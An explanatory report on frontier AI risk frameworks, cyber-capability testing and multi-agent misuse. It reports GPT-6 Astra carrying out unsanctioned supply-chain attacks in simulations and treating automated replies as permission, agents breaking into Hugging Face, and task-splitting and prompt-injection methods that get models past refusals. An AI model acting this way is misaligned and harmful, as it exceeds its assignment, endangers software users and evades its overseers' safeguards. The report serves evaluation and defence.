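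OpenAI defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law has a lower threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The hypothetical attack on sixty hospitals would cost €420 million, so it would have to happen almost 500 times to cost €200 billion. The invoice fraud would cost each firm $150,000, so it would have to succeed about 1.3 million times to cost $200 billion. OpenAI also acts against smaller crimes, but outside this framework.

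Three dangers currently meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet them. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

The requirement that risks be measurable is hard to apply to extreme scenarios, because a danger may be real before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI addresses this with a research list, which includes models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these dangers but has not set High or Critical levels for them.

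In the 2025 version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta, by contrast, starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, works out threat scenarios that could lead to them, and then identifies the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. This resembles the reverse stress tests that banks use. Meta's outcomes include large-scale fraud, so its framework would cover false invoices sent in vast numbers, whereas OpenAI does not track fraud as a separate category.

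The two approaches overlap, and OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria. Starting from outcomes makes it harder to overlook a harm just because no test for it exists, while starting from abilities gives testers something they can measure right away. Meta's top threshold also depends on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a scenario, so the same model could pass or fail depending on what other companies have already released.

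### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two levels for cyber attacks. Both mention zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have had no days to fix.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model during development and protect it against misuse before release |
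| Critical | Find zero-days and build working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards strict enough for this level |

Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the High level makes existing dangers considerably worse, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The Critical level therefore covers extreme but plausible scenarios. OpenAI accepts that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

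The boundary between High and Critical is blurry. In a later explanation, OpenAI described a High model as one that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or help substantially with complex, stealthy intrusions. This sounds much like Critical, which differs in words such as "many", "hardened" and "without human intervention", and the framework does not define how many systems count as "many". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that High is vague and that Critical sounds extremely high. It also raises the concern that AI could greatly boost human hackers before it automates anything.

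OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The group can ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming, and then judges the evidence as a whole rather than relying on any single score. It recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. This process allows the group to consider evidence that benchmarks don't capture, but it leaves the judgement to people whose company wants to release the model.

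### "The Last Ones"

The Critical level partly concerns complete attacks, and separate hacking puzzles are a poor guide to those. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test something closer to a complete attack. It imitates a company's network, and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, in which the model surveys the network, steals passwords and moves from machine to machine. The Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the chain.

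In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later the Institute added results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps | True success rates compatible with the result |
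|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | – | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | – | 11% to 60% |

The last column gives a standard 95 percent interval, which is wide because there were only ten runs. If the model's true success rate is 11 percent, the share of successes in a set of ten runs has a standard deviation of √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 10), or about 10 percentage points. The observed 30 percent is just under two standard deviations above 11 percent, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. If the true rate is 60 percent, the standard deviation is about 15 points, and 30 percent is just under two standard deviations below the true rate.

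Completions alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good as the older one. If both versions had a 45 percent chance of success on each run, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. GPT-5.5's score also changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it 2 completions in 10, based on an earlier report by the Institute.

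A small improvement can also double the number of completed runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30 percent of its runs would succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time, and one that finished 60 percent would succeed 98.4 percent of the time. Because small error rates compound over a long attack, a model may fail nearly every run for a while and then start to finish many of them after a modest gain in reliability.

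The uncertainty hardly matters for some purposes. One completed run proves that the model can do the whole chain. An attacker who can retry freely also cares less about the success rate than about getting in eventually. Even if each attempt had only an 11 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

In a real company, however, retrying is usually risky because a failed attempt may alert somebody. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and lacks much of the defensive software that companies use, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The network is small and weakly protected, and the model starts with access to it. The Institute therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

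*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares AI agents' attacks on several simulated networks with and without other AI agents defending them. Depending on the network, the attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases without defenders and in 0 to 55 percent with them. In a simulated military network of 15 machines, the defending agent kept the attacker out of every machine. In a simulated company, the attacker still got in, but the defender tripled the time this took and cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent. A score from an undefended range therefore probably overstates what a model could do to a careful organisation, though by how much depends on the organisation.

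The range could also understate the danger. The Institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A criminal with more money could continue. In the May tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved the Institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. The April version could not complete it. A developer who tests an early version and then keeps training may therefore release a noticeably stronger model than the one it tested.

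### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026. Six months later Astra was approaching the next level.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the environments in which it tested the model, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

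Eleven days later OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. OpenAI now required monitoring that used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

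OpenAI made the designation on 1 September. The evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) began with a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then gave it a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security company Irregular also measured a sharp increase in ability, partly on real, up-to-date software with no planted flaws.

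OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version has Astra's general abilities but refuses advanced hacking tasks. OpenAI limited advanced cyber security work to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

One of its reasons was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a collection of attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The share that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, which is a big improvement, but a determined attacker makes more than one attempt. If each of ten independent attempts has an 8.5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 59 percent. The true figure may well be lower,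 because real attempts resemble one another. OpenAI also filters requests and answers, refuses more from accounts that look risky, and can close accounts. The 91.5 percent is best read as a measure of how many jailbreak attempts these other safeguards still need to stop.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Critical designation came two weeks later. In November, OpenAI described its current practice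 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from isolated environments during training to monitoring after release, but version 3 of the framework does not seem to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI can say that it kept to the spirit of the rule. It stopped the work that fell short of the new controls, restarted the large training run on 28 August only after those controls were in place, and announced what the safeguards had to achieve. Critics can answer that some work on Astra continued throughout, and that OpenAI set the standard at about the same time that it decided Astra met it. A developer that sets a standard after seeing the results can choose one it already meets, so the framework was weakest as an advance commitment at the level where the stakes were highest.

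### Astra's behaviour in a simulation

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also had to cover attacks that nobody had asked it to carry out. The UK AI Security Institute tested for such attacks before Astra's public release but published the results only on 28 September, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

The testers asked Astra only to complete a cyber security evaluation. Other AI models simulated everything else, including the computers and people Astra dealt with, so nothing it did could reach a real system. The testers also switched off the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. They then counted how often it completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install.

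Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. The testers then gave stricter instructions that limited the assignment to certain local systems, but Astra still did it occasionally. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

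The result is relevant to misuse, even though this was not a misuse test, because a malicious person could give an agent a vague goal and let it work out how to reach it. The percentage does not predict how often Astra would attack real software, because OpenAI's public version has the filters on and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The Institute calls the second reason the main limitation of its results, but still considers it possible that the model would attempt such things outside a simulation.

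OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one set, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another simulation from OpenAI's documents, with 54,218 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers raised 34 serious flags for Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol.

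These results can all be correct. OpenAI looked mostly at whether Astra obeys explicit restrictions, and the Institute's stricter instructions did make the attacks rarer. OpenAI also based its temptation test on the Hugging Face incident, which had already influenced the company's work on Astra's safety. Astra may therefore have got better at avoiding that kind of trap, while the Institute set different ones. Anyone relying on OpenAI's tests alone would have concluded that Astra stays within its limits more reliably than its predecessor, which would have been wrong in at least one kind of situation.

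Both organisations used past incidents to design their tests. The Institute found this valuable but said that nobody yet has a good method for spotting failures not seen in any earlier model.

### Caution and the cost to defenders

People who protect computer networks need the same skills as people who attack them. A hospital's security team wants to find unknown flaws in its software before a criminal does, and its request for help looks much like a criminal's. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. They may slow or stop honest work, sometimes on tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users may get the chance to review a flagged action, but a task that runs through OpenAI's API stops.

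Some wrongful stops are hard to avoid because malicious tasks are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 95 of them and wrongly stops 1 percent of the honest ones. That is an excellent monitor by most standards, yet it stops almost 10,000 honest tasks, so about 99 of every 100 tasks it stops are honest. OpenAI could loosen the monitor, but then more malicious tasks would get through.

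Whether the restriction is worth its cost depends on how much an unrestricted release would raise the chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure. If it raised the chance of a $200 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add $200 million in expected losses, and restricting Astra would be worthwhile if it cost defenders less than that. If the increase in risk were a hundred times smaller, the restriction would be worthwhile only if it cost them less than $2 million, so it would probably be a mistake. SaferAI's researchers struggled to estimate the risk from even ordinary ransomware to within a factor of ten, so this kind of calculation can't settle whether to restrict Astra.

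The better case for caution is that OpenAI can widen access next month if it has been too strict, but it cannot undo an attack on a power grid or take back knowledge of a flaw that has already spread among criminals. The forum post on the framework reasonably counters that a company that hosts its model can withdraw it, and that small misuse will probably come to light before large misuse does. But dangerous attacks don't reliably start small, which makes this counterargument less reassuring.

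Delay also becomes less useful over time, because other developers will build models with similar abilities, and some may publish the weights. A restriction then gives defenders a few months to repair their systems, and they can repair much more if they have the model. So the sensible compromise is to give vetted defenders early access and make everyone else wait longer, which is roughly what OpenAI planned. The plan's success depends on how quickly defenders are vetted and whether they include hospitals and small software makers as well as large security companies. On 5 November OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for cyber security work, which appears in its *Safety* news listing.

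Later evidence suggests that the Critical designation was justified. On 1 December the Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a harder range called "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger protections. Unlike in "The Last Ones", the designers had not planted any way in. They had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

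Twelve successes out of twelve is a far stronger result than three out of ten, and would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 75 percent. But the testers had disabled the safeguards, and the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

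### Who may test an unreleased model

The public knows about Astra's behaviour in the simulation because OpenAI let a government institute test the model early. Neither the United States nor Britain requires companies to allow such testing.

In August 2026, the US government completed a voluntary framework for testing, before release, whether the most advanced American AI models can carry out cyber attacks. President Trump had called for the framework in an executive order of 2 June, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government invites companies to take part, and talks about the next steps had begun when it announced the framework.

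Britain has no leading AI developer of its own and depends on voluntary agreements with foreign ones. In September, Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the Institute Mythos 5.1, because only certain American organisations could have the model. He pointed out that the Institute had tested Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold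 models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government said the two countries were still working closely together.

The American concern has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in hardened software could be used as a weapon, and every additional organisation that holds an unprotected copy is another place it could be stolen from. A government that sees the model first can also repair its own systems first. But the time before a release is short, so if the tests must happen one after the other, the British testers may not start until after the decision has been made. The world could then lose findings like those from their simulation of Astra, which revealed a weakness that OpenAI's published tests had not.

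The dispute eased within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The same month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he sounds confident about the access but concedes that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

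The Institute seems to have still had OpenAI's cooperation when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in December, because it ran the model with the safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. It is still unclear whether Anthropic ever gave the Institute Mythos 5.1.

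## Misuse that combines several models or agents

The cyber tests of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra measured what one model could do by itself. But someone misusing AI can use several models, and agents increasingly exchange messages with other people's agents. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) first set out what this means for testing before release. It showed that two models can together complete harmful tasks that neither can complete alone.

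### A capable model and a willing one

Jones and colleagues tested whether an attacker could misuse two models together when each looked fairly safe alone. In 2024, the most capable models refused most harmful requests, while smaller open-weight models refused few but often lacked the skill to carry them out. In the tests, the capable model did the difficult part of each task, which looked harmless, so the attacker didn't have to trick it into breaking its rules. The weak model did the easy part, which was openly harmful.

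In the main experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the program worked and contained the flaw. In one control, each model attempted the whole task from a single request. In a second, each model did both parts itself, to show whether any gain came from dividing the task or from using two models.

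| Model | Alone, one request | Alone, both parts | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

In the clearest case, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded in 42.7 percent of tasks, while neither succeeded in more than 3.3 percent alone. (The paper's table gives 3.3 percent, but its text gives 3 percent.) Dividing the task did not help when one model did both parts, so the gain came from combining the models.

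Combining models was also more effective in the other experiments. For sexually explicit images, two image models together succeeded in 14, 30 and 54 percent of cases on three sets of prompts, while the better single model succeeded in 4, 2 and 12 percent. On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded in 10.8 percent of cases and Claude 3 Opus in 1.5 percent, but together they reached 21.5 percent. A combination also wrote more effective manipulative tweets, although GPT-4 simulated the readers.

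GPT-4 also graded the programs and scripts, and Claude had written the tasks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the capable models, and a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model. They argue that combinations would remain dangerous even if nobody could jailbreak the capable model.

### How much the second model adds

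The success rate of a combination can make a new model look worse than it is. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore subtract what the attacker could already do with the weak model:

**uplift = success with both models − success with the weak model alone**

With the better of the two single-model results as the baseline, Claude 3 Opus added 39.4 percentage points to Llama 2 70B but only 6 points to Mixtral, which could already do a quarter of the tasks. Given the margins of error, the 6-point gain might be chance. Llama 2 13B also gained little, but because it was too weak to finish even the easy part reliably. The danger was greatest when the unguarded model could use a good answer that it could not have produced itself.

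A developer about to release a model should also subtract the success rate of existing combinations from that of combinations with the new model. Mistral succeeded in 42.0 percent of the programming tasks with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, and in 49.7 percent with Opus. For somebody who already had Mistral and Haiku, Opus added about 8 percentage points rather than 25. Without this comparison, almost any capable model would fail a combination test, even if it were only good at explaining things clearly.

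### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

Models refuse individual requests, but the harm comes from the project as a whole. Jones and colleagues formally describe an attacker who chooses a model and a request at each turn, after seeing all the earlier answers, and who wins as soon as one answer has the harmful property. Because each model receives only some of the requests, it can answer them all correctly, by any reasonable standard, and still contribute to the harmful result.

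Brown and colleagues cite a real case, reported by OpenAI, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. Their requests were for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for. The requests behind the invoice fraud would look just as ordinary. An attacker can also spread them over several months and several accounts, so nobody who sees one conversation has reason to connect it with the others.

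### Results with newer models

Brown and colleagues tested the idea again with models up to GPT-5. They generated 4,800 candidate questions about biology and computer security, and kept those that guarded models refused, weak models got wrong, and capable models without strict safeguards could answer. Only 50 biology questions remained for the main test. GPT-5 answered only 1.3 percent of these correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. The best jailbreak they tried raised this to 18.7 percent. When a small open-weight model divided the questions and assembled the answers, the figure was 50.6 percent.

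The questions were multiple-choice, so some of that 50.6 percent is lucky guessing, and choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out a biological project. Dividing the questions helped most against the models with the strictest refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini, which rarely refused, rose from 77.7 percent to only about 82 percent. Dividing the questions made the results worse on harmless questions that the capable model would answer.

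By 2026 researchers were testing agents that act in office software, which is closer to real misuse than testing how models answer questions. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, tampering with records and financial crime. An AI model split each task into about six subtasks. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then worked through the subtasks with no memory of the earlier ones, as if each request had come from a new account.

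Six of the seven models refused 88 to 96 percent of the tasks when given them whole, but when the tasks were divided, they refused any part of only 5.5 to 16.6 percent. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8 percent to between 42.7 and 68.3 percent. The seventh, a smaller open-weight model that already refused little, saw its full-completion rate rise from 15.7 to 32 percent.

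In this experiment, Kothamasu and colleagues designed every piece of the project to look harmless, and three separate safety filters each labelled about 97 percent of the pieces as benign. This is why each model could work without a partner, whereas dividing a task between two sessions of the same model achieved nothing in 2024. One of the two parts in the 2024 test was openly harmful, and Claude refused it. An attacker therefore needs a second, unguarded model only when some piece of the project still looks harmful.

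When agents failed to complete a divided task, they had refused in at most 32 percent of cases and made mistakes in the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than some smaller models, apparently because they overthought simple steps. These mistakes are weak protection against misuse, since developers are working to make agents more reliable.

Testing single requests to one model misses what a person could do by combining several models or accumulating results across sessions. A test of the combined system would give the tester a harmful goal, a realistic set of models and a fixed budget, and measure how often the whole project succeeds. It would compare that success rate with the best result from any one model and with that of the best combination already available.

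### Hostile content that reaches an agent

In the cases so far, the attacker is the user. An attacker can also place instructions in an email, a file or a web page for an innocent user's agent to read.

A network of government AI institutes included this danger in a joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. A third group was risky because the instructions were unclear, for example when two recipients had the same name.

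The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or could not use its tools well enough to finish an unclear one. Some passes were undeserved because the agent copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction. The testers ran each task once per language and model, and warned against reading much into small differences.

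Grading was another problem because two AI judges disagreed with human graders on about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and were usually more lenient. The judges classified one task as benign even though the agent was instructed to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one.

Britain led the cyber part of the joint testing exercise, in which institutes tested two open models on practice tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. But Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's cyber range, so a limit that is high enough for one model can badly understate what another can do. In the joint exercise, the agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed.

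All these tests examined single agents with tools. None of the agents could pass a hostile instruction to another agent, so the tests could not measure how far such an instruction would spread.

### From one agent to a network

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail: agents with the same goal may coordinate badly, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including the way effects spread through a network and the new security weaknesses that arise when agents interact. Many of these failures can happen without a malicious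 person, but an attacker can exploit several of them.

A single agent's test score is not enough to predict how far a hostile instruction will spread through a network of agents. Suppose each agent that receives the instruction has a 20 percent chance of obeying it and forwarding it to everyone it writes to. If each agent writes to four others, each compromised agent compromises 0.8 more on average, and the spread dies out after about five agents in total. If each agent writes to six others, the average rises to 1.2 and the instruction may spread through the whole network, although the single-agent test still gives 20 percent.

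Some evidence suggests that networks of agents are harder to protect than individual agents. In a simulated market, Microsoft found that smaller models were vulnerable to hostile instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Microsoft Research's later *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) found that even GPT-5 struggled as single malicious messages spread through a network. The two experiments used different models, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

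In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) varied the connections between agents while keeping the agents the same. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one of them, the attacker, stubbornly defended a wrong answer. The researchers tested six model families on 100 questions from each of two sets, one about common sense and one about choosing the right software tool. They counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group answered correctly without the attacker.

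These answers went wrong 65 percent of the time when the hostile agent was at the centre of a star network, where the other agents could communicate only through it. The rate was 33 percent when all the agents could communicate with each other, and 24 percent when the hostile agent was at the edge of the star.

Abedini and colleagues explain the order with a formula that social scientists use for human opinions. In a simplified version, each honest agent's final view is half its own first view and half the average of what it hears. If the only voice it hears is a hostile centre, the attacker determines 50 percent of its view. In the fully connected group, an honest agent hears the attacker and four other honest agents. If *x* is the attacker's share of each honest agent's view, then

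**x = ½ × (⅕ × 1 + ⅘ × x)**

which gives about 17 percent. An attacker at the edge must first persuade the centre, and the same reasoning gives it 12.5 percent of the centre's view and about 6 percent of everyone else's. These shares are not predictions of how many answers will change, but they put the three arrangements in the order that the experiment found.

The formula also shows that adding honest agents, or making them more stubborn, weakens the attacker. Both have drawbacks, since more agents need more computing and very stubborn ones no longer learn from each other. The experiment is better evidence about where an attack spreads than about how much harm it does, because a wrong answer to a common-sense question is very different from a harm such as a stolen payment.

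Misuse is harder to observe when it is also spread over time. An agent may store a hostile instruction in its long-term memory and act on it weeks later, during an unrelated job. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. The survey covers only part of the field because it excludes misuse by people, and Chu classified the papers without a second reviewer. Still, the gap is serious for anyone who relies on tests that last an hour.

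To test a connected system, testers would place one hostile message at a realistic entry point. They would record how many agents it reaches, how many act on it, how long it stays in memory, and whether anyone notices. They should repeat the test from other entry points, because changing the hostile agent's position nearly tripled the success rate in Abedini and colleagues' experiment.

### Many agents on one service

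Harm can also build up when agents never communicate. Suppose a bank's fraud team can examine 200 suspicious payments a day. One agent that attempts three false payments causes little trouble. A hundred such agents attempt 300, and the team must either let 100 through unexamined or delay them all, including honest payments that look suspicious. Each agent behaves exactly as it did when tested alone, so no test of one agent would reveal that 67 of them are enough to exceed the team's capacity.

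The new security threats that Hammond and colleagues list include attacks by swarms of agents and by groups whose members have different abilities. Experiments on this setting seem scarcer than on the other two, perhaps because a realistic experiment requires the agents, a copy of the service they attack, and the staff who defend it.

Testers would increase the number of agents in stages, such as from one to ten to a hundred, and record when the service's protections begin to fail. They should run the agents both on one account and on separate accounts, since a limit on each account doesn't limit total use across accounts. They should also let the agents communicate in some runs, because OpenAI's agents coordinated during the July 2026 test that reached Hugging Face.

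### Choosing which connections to test

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Suppose a developer wants to sell its new model to engineering firms as an email agent. The system around it has ten components: the email agent, a web-research agent, a public chatbot, the firm's shared memory, its supplier records, its payment system, its calendar, its file storage, a supplier's agent that runs on another company's model, and an open-weight model that an attacker could use. These form 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 120 possible triples (10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6). At two working days per test, one team would need 330 working days to test them all. In the 20 working days that the European Code suggests for most evaluations, the team could do ten tests.

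The testers can first discard pairs that exchange nothing. They can then score the rest from 1 to 5 on three questions. Access means how easily an outsider can feed something into the connection. Reach means how many other components or people the effect could spread to. Harm means how bad the worst plausible result would be. These scores are invented:

| Connection | Access | Reach | Harm | Product |
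|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-research agent and shared memory | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Supplier's agent and email agent | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Email agent and supplier records | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Supplier records and payment system | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Calendar and file storage | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The shared memory scores highest for reach because every agent reads it, which makes it similar to the centre of the star in Abedini and colleagues' experiment.

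Multiplying the scores is convenient, but it ranks the connection between the supplier records and the payment system near the bottom, because outsiders cannot write to it directly. That rank is misleading, since this is the connection through which money leaves the firm. If the testers examine the email agent with the supplier records, they may find that the agent enters a new bank account after a convincing message, but no money moves. If they examine the supplier records with the payment system, the system pays the account on file, as it should. Only a test of all three would show that a stranger's email can redirect a payment.

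So the ranking needs a second step, a reverse stress test in which testers trace the worst outcomes back to places where an outsider can write something. They examine each of those paths as a whole, even if one link has a low score. It also makes sense to spend one or two of the ten tests on connections chosen at random from the rest. If one of those is dangerous, the scores were wrong, and the team should revise them before trusting the other results.

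### Other companies' models

Developers can object that no company can test every combination of models. A company cannot access its competitors' logs, unreleased models, or model versions with the safeguards removed. A combination may also include a model that nobody has built yet. The European Code mentions interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but requiring a company to foresee these interactions does not enable it to test them.

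The objection is weaker when one person uses several models. A competitor's guarded model adds little to the combination, because it can usually do much the same harmless work as the developer's own. The attacker still needs a model that accepts the openly harmful part, and an open-weight model can fill that role. The developer can test its own model together with an open-weight one before release, without anyone's permission. The objection is much stronger for agents that exchange messages, because the test must also measure how the other company's agent behaves.

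Shared tests would help there. The joint exercise showed that institutes in several countries can divide the work and run the same tasks, but that agreeing on what counts as a pass takes a lot of effort. The agents in that exercise worked alone, but an institute with early access to models from several companies could test those models together. Britain's institute has had such access, though it has no right to it.

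Monitoring across accounts can catch some of what the tests miss. Brown and colleagues measured a detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 50 percent equals guessing. A standard filter that read messages one at a time scored 60 percent on divided requests, and 76 percent after training on examples of such attacks. A larger model that looked at each user's most suspicious messages together scored 86 percent at telling harmful users from harmless ones. It still flagged too many honest users when only a small share of an attacker's messages were harmful.

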